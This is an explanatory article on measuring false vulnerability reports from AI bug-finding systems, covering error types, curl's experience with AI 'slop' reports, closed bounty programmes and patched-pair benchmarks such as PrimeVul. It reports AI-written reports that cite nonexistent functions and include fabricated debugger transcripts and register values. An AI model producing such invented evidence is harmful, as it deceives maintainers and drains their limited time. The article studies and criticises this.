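# Known-clean targets for measuring false vulnerability reports by AI bug-finding systems

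## What counts as a false vulnerability report, and what a clean target measures

A known-clean target is a piece of code or a running system that evaluators have reason to believe lacks a given security flaw. They run an AI bug-finding system on it and count how often the system reports the flaw anyway. Every such report is an error, so the count measures how prone the system is to false alarms. This now matters in practice because AI systems write many vulnerability reports, and people have to check them, including the false ones.

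A *bug* is a mistake that makes a program behave in a way its developers did not intend. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that an attacker can use to do harm. The CVE Program, which runs the international catalogue of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, defines the term in its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). The definition covers weaknesses that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, as well as conditions that allow the "violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Because the definition includes policy violations, whether some behaviour is a vulnerability depends on what the project set out to prevent.

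A *threat model* is a project's written statement of who the attacker is, what the attacker already controls, and what the project is trying to protect. Three or four paragraphs are enough for most projects, according to *not a security issue* (2026), an essay on how maintainers can word such statements. Operating systems need more. Linux kernel developers wrote a separate document on what the kernel does and does not protect against, because unstated assumptions kept confusing bug reporters.

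Developers have long searched for flaws with static analysers and fuzzers. A *static analyser* reads source code without running it and looks for patterns that tend to cause errors. A *fuzzer* runs the program on huge numbers of malformed inputs and records the ones that crash it. An *AI bug-finding agent* is a language model connected to tools that let it open files and run commands. It reads the output, chooses its next step, and writes up its findings in prose. Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he credits AI analysers with spotting code that contradicts its own comments or departs from a network protocol's specification. But Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation, quoted on the security vendor Socket's blog, complains that AI-written reports look legitimate at first glance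 and so take time to refute.

### Four ways for a report to be wrong

The crudest false report is a *phantom*, which cites code or a crash that does not exist. Chromium's *Shepherding AI Reports*, a guide for people who sort incoming reports about Google's Chrome browser, lists the signs. They include function and file names that appear nowhere in the code, and stack traces (records of which function called which before a crash) that no run of the program could produce. Some reports include a *proof of concept* (an input or script that should trigger the flaw) that calls interfaces Chrome does not have.

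Letting the model run commands does not prevent this. In the August 2025 Black Hat talk *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, Dolan-Gavitt showed an agent that appeared to have extracted a target's password file. Because of a quoting mistake in the command, the agent had read its own password file instead. Dolan-Gavitt works for XBOW, which sells AI penetration testing, and the talk argued for the automatic checks that XBOW applies to its agents' claims.

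In a *misreading*, the code exists and behaves safely. Pigweed's *Handling false positives*, written for developers on a Google software project, gives two examples. One is a division that would fail if the divisor were zero, in code that runs only when the divisor is not zero. The other is an object that other code seems able to use after the program has freed its memory, a well-known way to take over a C or C++ program. The object's clean-up routine notifies the dispatcher, which cancels every pending call before the memory is freed. In both examples, what makes the code safe is outside the line that looks dangerous, so a reader who checks only that line will get it wrong. In a more obvious example from Larson, a scanning tool flagged urllib3, a Python networking library, for using the obsolete protocol SSLv2, when the flagged code switches SSLv2 off.

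An *assumed breach* describes behaviour that really occurs, but only after something else has already gone badly wrong. The software maintainer who writes as defnull gives four examples from reports they received, in *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*:

- A web application serves files from a public directory. If that directory contains a link to the system's password file, an attacker may be able to download the password file.
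- A web framework lets developers add their own headers to responses. If a developer passes untrusted input straight into a header, and the surrounding server software also ignores the HTTP specification and forwards invalid characters, an attacker may be able to inject headers.
- An application decodes signed cookies with a Python format that can execute code. If the signing key leaks, an attacker can forge a cookie and run commands on the server.
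- An internal function raises an error on malformed text. The report called this a denial-of-service flaw, but its proof of concept called the internal function directly and so skipped the safeguards that normally surround it.

The planted link, the reckless developer and the leaked key each cause the damage before the audited software does anything unusual, so without that precondition there is no finding. People made this mistake long before language models did. Raymond Chen (2026), in *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway*, describes a report to Microsoft that an attacker could disable Windows security features by editing certain registry keys. Only an administrator can edit those keys, and the keys exist to set security policy. Chen sees such reports so often that he wrote this one up before realising he had already published one just like it.

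defnull does allow exceptions. A bug that drastically worsens the effect of some other common bug deserves a fix, though usually through an ordinary public issue. He or she also observes that fabricated preconditions turn up most often when somebody explicitly asks an AI tool for vulnerabilities in software that has no obvious ones. That is a fair description of running the tool on a clean target.

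The last kind of error is the *plain bug*, a real defect with no security effect. Under the CVE Program's rules, behaviour without a security impact should not count as a vulnerability. Projects differ in what they count as a security impact. If a malicious server can crash curl but do nothing worse, curl's disclosure policy generally treats that as a bug, because such a server can already stall a transfer or flood it with data. According to the Linux kernel's *Security bugs*, most reports sent to the kernel's security team are bugs misjudged as vulnerabilities by reporters who did not know the threat model.

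When a function's behaviour contradicts its documentation, whether the mismatch is a security issue depends on what was documented. If the function is documented to return null on error but throws an exception, the mismatch is an ordinary bug. If it is documented to escape HTML but does not, classifying the report as *not a security issue* would count a real vulnerability as a false report, since somebody may have relied on the escaping for safety.

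These distinctions can greatly change the measured rate of false reports. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* covers 45 claimed vulnerabilities that a free scanning service from Anthropic, which sells the underlying models, sent to curl in November 2026. The maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as bugs but not vulnerabilities, found that three were not even bugs, and judged one completely wrong. The false-report rate is 89% (40 of 45) if every unconfirmed vulnerability counts as false, but 9% (four of 45) if only the reports that identified no problem at all do.

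The wider count is the relevant one here because a false report claims a vulnerability that does not exist in the target under the project's stated threat model. This definition makes the count depend on the threat model, which can change. curl's maintainers had been getting stricter about low-severity vulnerabilities during 2026, so they might have accepted a few of the 36 a year earlier.

A working proof of concept does not remove that dependence. It rules out phantoms and misreadings if it ran against the right machine, but it does much less against the other two errors. *not a security issue* describes running AI scanners on curl, one of which produced a real crash with a 150,000-line configuration file. The finding was accurate, but curl's policy excludes it because an attacker who controls someone's curl configuration or command line can already do worse. Dolan-Gavitt reports the same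 problem at XBOW. Many home storage devices let their web interface read any file on the server by design, so an agent that retrieves a secret file from one has only used an intended feature.

### Which of these errors a clean target can catch

Detecting phantoms hardly requires a clean target, because a search of the code will show that the named function doesn't exist, whether or not the code has other flaws. Clean targets are best suited to measuring misreadings, especially when the safe code closely resembles vulnerable code, as in a *patched pair* (a vulnerable piece of code together with the same code after the fix).

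Evaluators can fairly count assumed breaches and plain bugs as errors if they set a threat model beforehand, give it to the system with the code, and the system's report ignores it. Otherwise, they are marking the system against a rule it had no way to know. There is some evidence that having a written policy matters in practice. The scanners in *not a security issue* loaded curl's policy file, labelled a whole class of their own findings as outside it, and produced less noise than comparable runs on projects without a written policy. This was one person's informal comparison, without published counts.

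The form of the test also matters. If evaluators give a model a single function without the rest of its program and ask whether it is vulnerable, the model has to guess whether the function is internal, like defnull's, or one that anyone on the internet can reach. If the model answers only "yes", the evaluators can count wrong answers but can't tell whether the model misread the code or assumed a breach.

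Two other kinds of rejected report do not belong in the count. A *duplicate* describes a flaw that someone has already reported, which takes up maintainers' time but may be true. Duplicates are common with AI tools. The Linux kernel's security team finds that bugs discovered with AI help surface among several researchers at once, often on the same day. A *"won't fix"* decision can also apply to a real flaw. curl closes low- and medium-severity reports without action if they affect only releases more than three years old, and it declines problems that arise only with long-abandoned versions of other software. Chromium, in its guide, tells staff to close bogus AI reports as "WontFix". The same label can therefore cover both real findings that a project declined and bogus reports, so closing labels alone are not enough to calculate a false-report rate.

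Reports of flaws that developers have already fixed are harder to classify. The Linux developers receive many of them. Such a report is true of the old version but false of the current one, so the claim has to specify the version.

### The two-by-two table

Once evaluators have decided what counts as an error, they can sort every item in a test, such as each function, by whether it is vulnerable and whether the system reported it as vulnerable.

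| | Reported as vulnerable | Not reported |
|---|---|---|
| **Vulnerable** | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN): a missed flaw |
| **Clean** | false positive (FP): a false report | true negative (TN) |

Three rates come out of the table, and people often confuse them.

- *Sensitivity* is the share of vulnerable items that the system reports: TP / (TP + FN).
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of clean items that the system reports: FP / (FP + TN). *Specificity* is one minus this rate.
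- *Precision* is the share of the system's reports that are true: TP / (TP + FP).

Sensitivity uses only the top row, and the false-positive rate uses only the bottom row. Precision uses both, so it depends on the *base rate*, the share of items that are vulnerable.

In a program with 10,000 functions, of which 10 are vulnerable, a tool with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% would report 9 of the vulnerable functions and about 100 of the 9,990 clean ones. Only 9 of the 109 reports would describe real flaws, a precision of about 8%.

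On a test set of 1,000 functions, half of them vulnerable, the same tool reports 450 of the 500 vulnerable functions and 5 of the 500 clean ones, so its precision is 99%. A vendor could publish that figure in good faith, and the customer would still get eleven false reports for every true one.

The general formula, with base rate *b*, sensitivity *s* and false-positive rate *f*, is

precision = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

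The calculation is easier to follow as odds. The odds that a reported function is vulnerable equal the odds before the test multiplied by *s*/*f*, which is 90 here. Starting odds of 1 to 999 become roughly 1 to 11, and even odds become 90 to 1.

By the same formula, cutting the false-positive rate improves precision in the large program far more than raising sensitivity does. Raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% lifts precision only from 8% to 9%, while cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% lifts it from 8% to 47%. Dolan-Gavitt made the same argument with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where only about 1% of those who test positive are ill. XBOW has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the arithmetic is correct regardless. Nobody has a reliable base rate for real software, so the 8% is an illustration, not an estimate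 of how any actual tool performs.

Rates this low are also hard to measure. If a tool makes no false reports on 100 clean functions, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence, which would mean about 300 false reports in the large program. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, evaluators need about 3,000 clean functions with no false reports.

Maintainers' verdicts on incoming reports cannot replace this test, because they fill in only the left-hand column of the table. One scan of curl produced 45 findings, of which five were confirmed, a precision of 11%. The false-positive rate cannot be calculated from those figures, because it also depends on how much clean code the scanner did not flag. curl has more than 170,000 lines of C, so the false-positive rate per function may well have been small.

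A collection of known vulnerabilities leaves out the bottom row instead. On a test set made up entirely of vulnerable functions, a program that prints "vulnerable" whatever code it receives scores 100% for sensitivity. It also scores 100% for precision, because the set has no clean functions for it to flag wrongly. Its *flag rate*, the share of all items that it calls vulnerable, is 100% too, but a perfect tool would have the same flag rate on this set. Clean targets reveal the problem, because the program's false-positive rate on them is 100%. But a program that never reports anything has a perfect record on clean targets, so evaluators need both rows. If a tool's sensitivity equals its false-positive rate, its reports provide no information beyond the base rate.

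An agent that searches a whole project returns a list of reports, and there is no natural count of the places where it could have raised a false alarm but did not. Evaluators can instead treat each clean project as one item and record whether the agent reported any vulnerability in it. An agent that makes one false report on a project then scores the same as an agent that makes forty, so the number of reports per target is also worth publishing.

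### Three meanings of "clean"

All of this assumes that the bottom row contains only clean code. People use "clean" in three senses, and what a report on the target proves depends on the sense.

In the strongest sense of "clean", a target has no flaws, so every vulnerability report on it is false. It is almost impossible to know that a large program has no flaws.

A weaker claim is that the target has no flaw of a named kind, such as a memory-handling error. Any report of that kind is then false, but other reports must be checked individually. A target can meet this weaker claim and still have many vulnerabilities. By November 2026, curl's maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, and Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe language would most likely have prevented 14 of them. A version of curl without those 14 would still have had the other 67.

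In the weakest sense, a target is clean if nobody yet knows of a flaw in it. A report on such a target may be a real discovery, so evaluators who automatically mark it as false can penalise a system for being right. curl's 81 vulnerabilities illustrate this risk, since they came to light in code that its developers had fuzzed for years and repeatedly scanned with other tools.

Evaluators call a target clean because someone has fixed a known flaw in it, written it to be safe, audited it, tested it, or proved mathematically that it has some property.

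## Bogus reports to open-source projects and bug-bounty programmes

A *bug bounty* is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find vulnerabilities and report them privately. curl ran one from April 2019 to the end of January 2026 through HackerOne, a company that sells bounty and report-handling services. Stenberg published figures while it ran, so the reports curl received before language models were in common use can be compared with those it received afterwards.

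By October 2024 the bounty had attracted 477 reports, according to *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024). The maintainers confirmed 73 of them (about 15%) as vulnerabilities, classed 92 as ordinary bugs and 311 as neither, and had not yet decided on one. About two thirds of the reports therefore described no defect, in a period that Stenberg now calls "pre-AI". Those reports did little harm while maintainers could recognise most of them quickly, but by January 2024 Stenberg was already complaining that better-looking reports took longer to research and discard. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* (2026) repeats his complaint.

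Submissions then became more frequent, and a smaller share were genuine. In July 2025, Stenberg reported in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about two submissions were arriving a week. About 5% of that year's submissions were genuine vulnerabilities, and about 20% were *AI slop*, the maintainers' name for long, plausible, AI-written reports of flaws that don't exist. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), Stenberg wrote that three or four submissions were arriving a week by September. He later put the confirmed share for 2025 at below 5%. Maintainers read nineteen other reports for every real vulnerability when the confirmed share is 5%, compared with five or six when it is 15%.

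Slop cannot explain the whole fall in the confirmed share of reports. If 20% of reports had been slop and the rest had matched the older mix, the share would have dropped only from 15% to 12%. Stenberg suspected that AI had also misled many reporters whose submissions did not look AI-written. He wondered, too, whether reporters had already found the flaws that were easy to find in the first five years of the bounty. That would lower the base rate, and therefore precision, even if reporters were as careful as ever.

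In January 2026 seven submissions arrived within sixteen hours. Some described real bugs, but the maintainers spent "a good while" on them and concluded that none of the seven identified a vulnerability. They had received twenty submissions since the start of the year. Stenberg announced that the bounty would end on 31 January, to remove the incentive to submit badly researched reports. The programme had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

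The next day, in the talk *Open Source Security in spite of AI* (2026), Stenberg estimated that 30–70% of submissions were slop and said the exact rate was hard to assess. The range is too wide to be much of a measurement, but it fits what he had said in July, that he often suspected AI behind a poor report and could not tell for sure.

### One bogus report, step by step

In the same talk, Stenberg critiqued an AI-written report claiming a flaw in a curl function that does not exist. A missing name does not always prove fabrication, since an honest reporter can misspell a name or work from an old version.

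A fake transcript of a gdb session came next. No session had taken place, and the text only imitated gdb's output. A *debugger* such as gdb runs another program under its control and displays that program's internal state when it stops. Security researchers include debugger transcripts to show that they have reproduced a crash.

The transcript also included invented values for the processor's *registers*, the small storage slots that hold the values it is working on. Register contents can be the most persuasive part of a memory-corruption report, because if an attacker's data turns up in the register that determines which instruction runs next, the attacker may be able to take control of the program.

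Finally, the crash does not happen when someone runs the supposed trigger against curl. This check is decisive, but it takes the most work because somebody has to build the right version and recreate the conditions. All the other evidence was text, which a language model can produce without running anything. A reader who trusted the transcript would have had no reason to suspect the rest of the evidence.

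Asking the reporter for clarification may not help. Stenberg says the typical reporter copies questions into the model and pastes back long, apologetic answers that wander off the subject. In December 2023, he received a neatly written report of an overflow in curl's WebSocket code, with a proposed fix. He read the code three times in nineteen minutes before asking where the overflow was, then closed the report that afternoon after several rounds of invented answers.

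That report is one of the 21 slop submissions listed in Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops*. Judging by their titles, six of them are about alleged buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. One of the six concerns a server that curl uses only for its own tests. Even if that overflow were real, an attacker would need to find somebody running the test server.

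Maintainers also receive bogus reports that involve no fabrication. In Larson's urllib3 case, from December 2024, a text search would seem to support the report because the obsolete protocol's name appears in the code. Larson (2024), in *Slop security reports for open source*, named language models, spurious scanner results and a lack of critical thinking as possible causes of such reports. Stenberg has similar examples from before AI-generated reports became common, including claims that curl could read any file through a `file://` address, which is the intended behaviour.

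### The cost of checking

curl's security team had seven members in 2025. According to Stenberg's July post, each report occupied three or four of them, perhaps for half an hour each and sometimes for as long as three hours. That comes to between 1.5 and 12 person-hours per report. Eight of these reports had arrived in the week before he wrote, so by the same figures they took somewhere between 12 and 96 person-hours. Most of the team did not work on curl full time, and some may have had only three hours a week for it. A single bad report could use up all of that.

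The reporter's costs are close to zero by comparison. In the October 2026 talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg cited an example from Contrast Security, which sells application-security software. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them all at half an hour each would cost $128,000 in engineers' time. The half hour is an assumption, but it matches the low end of Stenberg's own range for one person.

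Large numbers of false reports can also lead maintainers to reject real ones. Stenberg lists this risk along with lost sleep and less work on everything else.

Better reports have not reduced the team's workload. In the October talk, Stenberg estimated that assessing a report takes between hours and days, and that higher-quality reports take longer because the maintainers have to work out exactly what the flaw allows before they can decide whether it is a vulnerability. The fix itself is usually quick. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports for July 2026, a break they announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). Afterwards, in *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg called the break possibly their best decision in a long while.

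### curl's recovery

When curl ended the bounty, it also moved its security reports from HackerOne to GitHub. Submissions dropped sharply in February, but the maintainers disliked the new system, partly because they could not publish rejected reports or label slop for later statistics. They returned to HackerOne on 1 March without restoring rewards, and curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still ruled out rewards in late October.

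The submissions changed from March onwards. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and the maintainers were confirming 15–16% of them as vulnerabilities, slightly more than in 2024. A larger share than before described real bugs with no security impact. Almost every reporter was using AI to some degree.

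He asked other maintainers on Mastodon whether they saw the same trend. People from more than two dozen projects, including Firefox, git, Python and the Linux kernel, said they did. He called the poll unscientific, and people who had noticed the trend were presumably more likely to answer.

The situation had barely changed by 22 October. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg wrote that slop reports had been "practically gone" since spring and that all the hundreds of reports received in the preceding months had involved AI. Many came with a working proof of concept. His earlier list of warning signs (perfect English, excessive politeness, too many bullet points) is therefore much less useful, because a maintainer who rejected everything that read like AI would now reject every report of a real vulnerability too.

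The remaining mistakes are mostly about security impact. Stenberg finds AI tools are still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability, though he says the same of human reporters. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), he complains about models that try strange combinations of curl's many options until something unexpected happens. The behaviour is real, but no application is likely to use that combination, or it would fail every time and the application's developers would notice at once.

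The team was still overwhelmed. From 26 October, curl asked reporters to submit low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities publicly on GitHub so that more people could help assess them. More than 90% of submissions in recent years had been below high severity. Stenberg accepted that attackers would get slightly more time to exploit some flaws, and described the change as part of a survival strategy.

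### Google and the Internet Bug Bounty

Google's experience in 2026 looks like the opposite of curl's. On 1 October, its Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Program stopped accepting reports of *product vulnerabilities*, meaning flaws in the software itself. Google blamed "a significant rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of which are not valid". The program has existed since August 2022 and covers projects such as the Go programming language and the Angular web framework.

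*AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) and other news reports described the submissions as AI-generated, but Google called them "automated", which could also cover conventional scanners. The journalists are probably right, because Google had been complaining about AI for months. *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a March warning about a surge of AI-generated reports. In an earlier notice, quoted in Briefly's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google*, Google objected to AI-generated submissions that contained hallucinations about how a flaw could be triggered and to others that described bugs with little security impact.

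In that notice, Google also began to require stronger evidence for some classes of project, such as a merged patch or a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, its fuzzing service for open-source software. The requirement may have helped, but not enough to prevent the freeze.

The freeze is narrower than some headlines suggest. Google still accepts supply-chain reports, which concern how its software is built and distributed, and is still processing reports it received before October. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) describes a suspension until 2027, and TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026) says it lasts until the end of the year. But Google promised only an update in the first quarter of 2027. It set no date for accepting product reports again, and there has been no sign of a reopening.

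The *Internet Bug Bounty*, a donation-funded programme that HackerOne has run since 2013, stopped taking submissions on 27 March 2026 for a different stated reason. HackerOne (2026) said that AI-assisted research was expanding vulnerability discovery and that the balance between findings and open-source projects' capacity to fix them had shifted, but it did not mention invalid reports.

That explanation is credible because the programme paid only for vulnerabilities that a project's maintainers had already confirmed, fixed and published. An invented flaw should therefore never have qualified, while a large number of real ones would strain both the maintainers and the donated money. But in late May a HackerOne spokesperson did not directly answer a journalist who asked whether AI-generated reports had played a part, according to an article carried by Blizine (2026).

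The programme was still closed in June, and no news of a reopening has followed. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers, had paid bounties from this fund since 2016 and explained in *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* that it had to pause them. curl's rewards came from the same fund, so eight weeks later curl would probably have had to find new money or stop paying for new reports anyway.

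Not all three closures are evidence of false reports. curl and Google complained of invalid submissions, but HackerOne's complaint was that people were finding real vulnerabilities faster than maintainers could fix them.

### Why curl recovered while Google closed its doors

Stenberg attributes the change to better tools. According to Elektroniktidningen, he wrote on LinkedIn that HackerOne had done "basically nothing new" that would explain it, and that maintainers saw the same improvement in many projects that do not use HackerOne. The maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js agreed with him. The contents of the reports also support this explanation, since a reporter whose tool builds a working proof of concept can check it before submitting.

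How people used AI tools, and whether anybody checked the output, must have made much of the difference in report quality. Google had trouble in October 2026 even though its reporters could use the better tools too. By February 2026, curl had fixed more than 100 issues that AI analysers had found, many of them through direct work with companies that sell such analysers. Those findings reached curl at roughly the same time as the bounty submissions of which fewer than one in twenty were real.

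Money is an obvious possible cause of bogus reports. Google's programme offered between $100 and $31,337 for a valid report, while curl now offers nothing. When a report takes almost no effort to produce, even a tiny chance of a reward makes it worth sending. Submissions to curl fell after the bounty ended, but curl moved reporting to GitHub at the same time, and some reporters may not have found the new address. Submissions then rose to record levels without any rewards, so many people are evidently willing to report flaws for free.

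HackerOne's comparison of curl with similar programmes also suggests that money was not the whole explanation. Over the year before curl ended its bounty, the number of reports it received rose sharply, while the numbers at other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, stayed mostly flat or declined slightly. Stenberg suspected that rewards were a big part of curl's problem, but he could not say why curl suffered more than the others.

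The type of project may also matter. curl is one program with a detailed public policy on what counts as a vulnerability. Google's programme covers many repositories of varying importance, with criteria that depend on the project and the kind of flaw. Someone can run an automated scan across all of them and submit whatever it reports. That would fit Google's word "automated", but Google has published nothing about how the submissions were made.

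Even less is known about who submits these reports. The curl project bans people who send slop and ridicules them in public, which may deter some of them. But a banned reporter can open a new HackerOne account, and Stenberg found that many offenders believed they were helping. Nobody has published a comparison of the people who report to curl with those who report to Google.

The two situations may differ less than they seem. In April, the month Stenberg declared the slop problem over, curl was still confirming only 15–16% of its reports as vulnerabilities. Google could truthfully say of similar results that the vast majority of submissions are not valid. Stenberg counts a report of a real bug as an improvement even if it has no security impact, whereas Google's programme pays for vulnerabilities and had complained about low-impact bugs. Without a breakdown of Google's rejected reports, there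 is no way to tell how many described bugs that didn't exist.

Better tools are the best-supported of these explanations for curl's many good reports. It is harder to say why the bad reports disappeared, because within about a month curl stopped paying for reports, moved reporting to GitHub and moved it back, while the tools were also improving.

### What a confirmation rate measures

The share of submissions that maintainers confirm measures precision after people have chosen what to send. Suppose a model reports 1,000 suspected vulnerabilities in a project, of which 20 are real. A reporter who submits all of them has a confirmation rate of 2%. Another reporter tries to reproduce each one first and submits only 25, including all 20 real ones, for a rate of 80%. The model's false-positive rate is the same in both cases.

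The rise from below 5% to 15–16% at curl does not establish that models now raise fewer false alarms, because it could also come from models testing suspected bugs before reporting them, or from the departure of reporters who never checked anything.

The rate also hides volume. The following figures are rough monthly averages worked out from Stenberg's numbers, with "more than one report a day" in spring 2026 taken as 30 a month:

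| Period | Reports per month | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to October 2024 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| First half of 2025 | 9 | fewer than 1 | 8 |
| Spring 2026 | 30 | 5 | 25 |

Precision was about the same in spring 2026 as in the first period, but it doesn't measure two things that changed. The maintainers had roughly four times as many unconfirmed reports to read, and the content of those reports was different. Up to October 2024, about two thirds of all submissions described no defect, whereas in 2026 a larger share described real bugs.

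The confirmation rate also depends on how a project counts duplicates. If five people report the same real flaw, and the project confirms the first report and closes the other four as duplicates, its rate could be 20% if it counts the four or 100% if it leaves them out. Stenberg gives his percentages without explaining how he treats duplicates.

Small samples are also a problem. In the first week after the July break, curl received seven reports and confirmed one, as Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*. That 14% confirmation rate is close to the spring figure, but one more confirmed report would have doubled it.

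The rate can also change as maintainers grow stricter. In October, Stenberg said he intended to decline more reports of flaws that do not hurt any real users, which would lower the rate even if the reports stayed the same. He is not completely free to do this, because a reporter can appeal within the CVE Program, and someone else may then assign a CVE number to a vulnerability that curl rejected.

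Even a consistent confirmation rate would not give a false-positive rate, because it leaves out the clean code that AI systems examined without reporting anything. Someone who runs an agent on curl and finds nothing has no reason to tell the maintainers, so the record omits both the clean code that the agent correctly left unflagged and the flaws it missed.

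## Repaired code as the clean target

When developers repair a vulnerability, the project's history keeps one version of the code with the flaw and one without it. Evaluators can give an AI system each version separately and count how often it flags the repaired one. They cannot get this count from maintainers' records.

### Building a patched pair

Developers save their work in *commits*, which record the changed lines and usually a short explanation. Many CVE entries link to the commit that fixed the vulnerability. Evaluators find the function that the commit changed and copy the versions from just before and just after the change.

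A function might copy a username from a network packet into a fixed-size buffer without checking the name's length. The fix might add two lines that reject any name too long for the buffer, leaving everything else the same, including the copying instruction, the variable names and the comments. A model that relies on the copying instruction alone will flag both versions. To classify both correctly, a model has to detect the new check and determine that no overlong name can get past it.

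Clean functions picked at random from the same program make an easier test than repaired functions. Many of them never handle untrusted input, so a model could score well just by telling packet parsers apart from functions that format dates. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of how far models defer to static analysers, gives another reason for pairing vulnerable code with its repaired version: the patch shows where the relevant code is, so evaluators can check whether a model's explanation concerns it.

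The fixed version is clean only of the flaw that the commit repaired. It may contain others, and some repairs don't fully work.

### From fourteen overflows to PrimeVul

The method is older than language models. In *Testing Static Analysis Tools Using Exploitable Buffer Overflows From Open Source Code*, Zitser, Lippmann and Leek (2004) tried five static analysers on 14 serious buffer overflows from three widely used internet servers. The tools they tried on all of Sendmail, a mail server with more than 145,000 lines of code, could not handle it, so they extracted the relevant code into small programs, which took five to seven hours each. They made a flawed and a corrected version of each program, with inputs that triggered the overflow in the flawed version but not in the corrected one.

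Two of the tools detected many of the flaws, the commercial PolySpace C Verifier 87% and the free Splint 57%, but both had false-alarm rates of roughly 50%. Zitser and colleagues wanted evaluators to report how often a tool that detects a flaw stops reporting it after the fix, because developers would not use a tool that kept reporting an error they had already corrected.

Extracting programs by hand limits the number of pairs. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (Risse and Böhme, 2023) takes functions directly from the histories of two projects, the video software FFmpeg and the machine emulator QEMU. The resulting dataset, VulnPatchPairs, has 26,200 C functions, half of them patched versions. Later checks found that many of the labels were wrong.

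Labels are wrong partly because a commit that fixes a vulnerability often changes the surrounding code too, and older datasets counted every function in such a commit as vulnerable. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, introduced PrimeVul, a dataset that labels a function vulnerable only if it is the sole function the fixing commit changed or if the expert description in the CVE entry identifies it. PrimeVul contains 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 benign C and C++ functions, covering 140 types of weakness.

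Ding and colleagues also removed duplicates. In one older dataset, 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions were exact copies of functions in the training data, so a model could have recognised them from memory. They also split PrimeVul by date so that no training code is newer than the test code.

They proposed two ways of scoring. The first sets a detector's threshold so that its false-positive rate stays below a limit such as 0.5%, then measures how many vulnerabilities it misses. This suits classifiers that output a probability, but not chat models that answer yes or no, because they have no threshold to adjust. The second uses patched pairs, and later studies have mostly adopted it for language models.

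### Four outcomes, and a model that never reads the code

A model gives a verdict on each version of the function in a pair, so there are four possible outcomes. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) compares real models with a *null model* that ignores the code and flags each version independently with the same probability *p*.

| Outcome | Vulnerable version | Fixed version | Null model | Null model at *p* = 0.8 |
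|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair-correct | flagged | cleared | *p*(1 − *p*) | 0.16 |
| Both flagged | flagged | flagged | *p*² | 0.64 |
| Both cleared | cleared | cleared | (1 − *p*)² | 0.04 |
| Reversed | cleared | flagged | *p*(1 − *p*) | 0.16 |

With *p* at 0.8, the null model gets 16% of pairs right without reading anything. It gets another 16% exactly backwards.

Many papers instead report *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. In terms of the two-by-two table,

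F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

On *n* pairs, the null model produces on average *pn* true positives, *pn* false positives and (1 − *p*)*n* false negatives. Its F1 is therefore 2*p* / (1 + 2*p*), which is 0.50 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.62 at *p* = 0.8. F1 reaches its maximum of 0.67 at *p* = 1, so a model that can't tell the versions apart scores best by flagging everything.

A useful tool can have a lower F1 than the model that flags everything. Suppose a scanner flags half of the vulnerable functions and a tenth of the fixed ones. A flag from this scanner multiplies the odds of a real flaw by five, while a flag from the model that flags everything doesn't change the odds. Yet the scanner's F1 is only 0.63. F1 has no term for true negatives, so it gives the scanner too little credit for the 90% of fixed functions it didn't flag.

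In *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories*, Yildiz, Teo and colleagues (2025) found almost exactly this behaviour in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They built JitVul, a set of 879 pairs, from PrimeVul's fixing commits. Given a plain prompt and only the function, GPT-4o had an F1 of 66%, close to the score for flagging everything, and got both versions right in 1% of pairs.

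F1 also changes with the share of functions that are vulnerable. GPT-4o-mini scored 56% on the JitVul pairs with the plain prompt, but 9% on a collection with 36 benign functions for every vulnerable one.

Pair-correct is harder to inflate, since flagging everything scores zero. It still counts lucky guesses, and random guessing can score up to 25%, the expected result for a fair coin. Cichoń and Dmitruk correct for this by subtracting the reversed pairs from the correct ones, and call the result the *net score*. The null model gets as many pairs reversed as correct, so its net score is zero whatever its flag rate.

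The net score equals sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. Sensitivity on a set of pairs is the pair-correct share plus the both-flagged share, and the false-positive rate is the reversed share plus the both-flagged share. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the both-flagged share and leaves the pair-correct share minus the reversed share, which is the net score.

### Sixty-eight models on six sets of pairs

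Cichoń (Striga and the University of Lodz) and Dmitruk (Striga) applied these measures in September 2026. They tested seven models, including recent ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, on pairs from five published sets and a sixth that they assembled. They tested another 61 open models, with 1.5 billion to 36 billion parameters, only on the sixth set.

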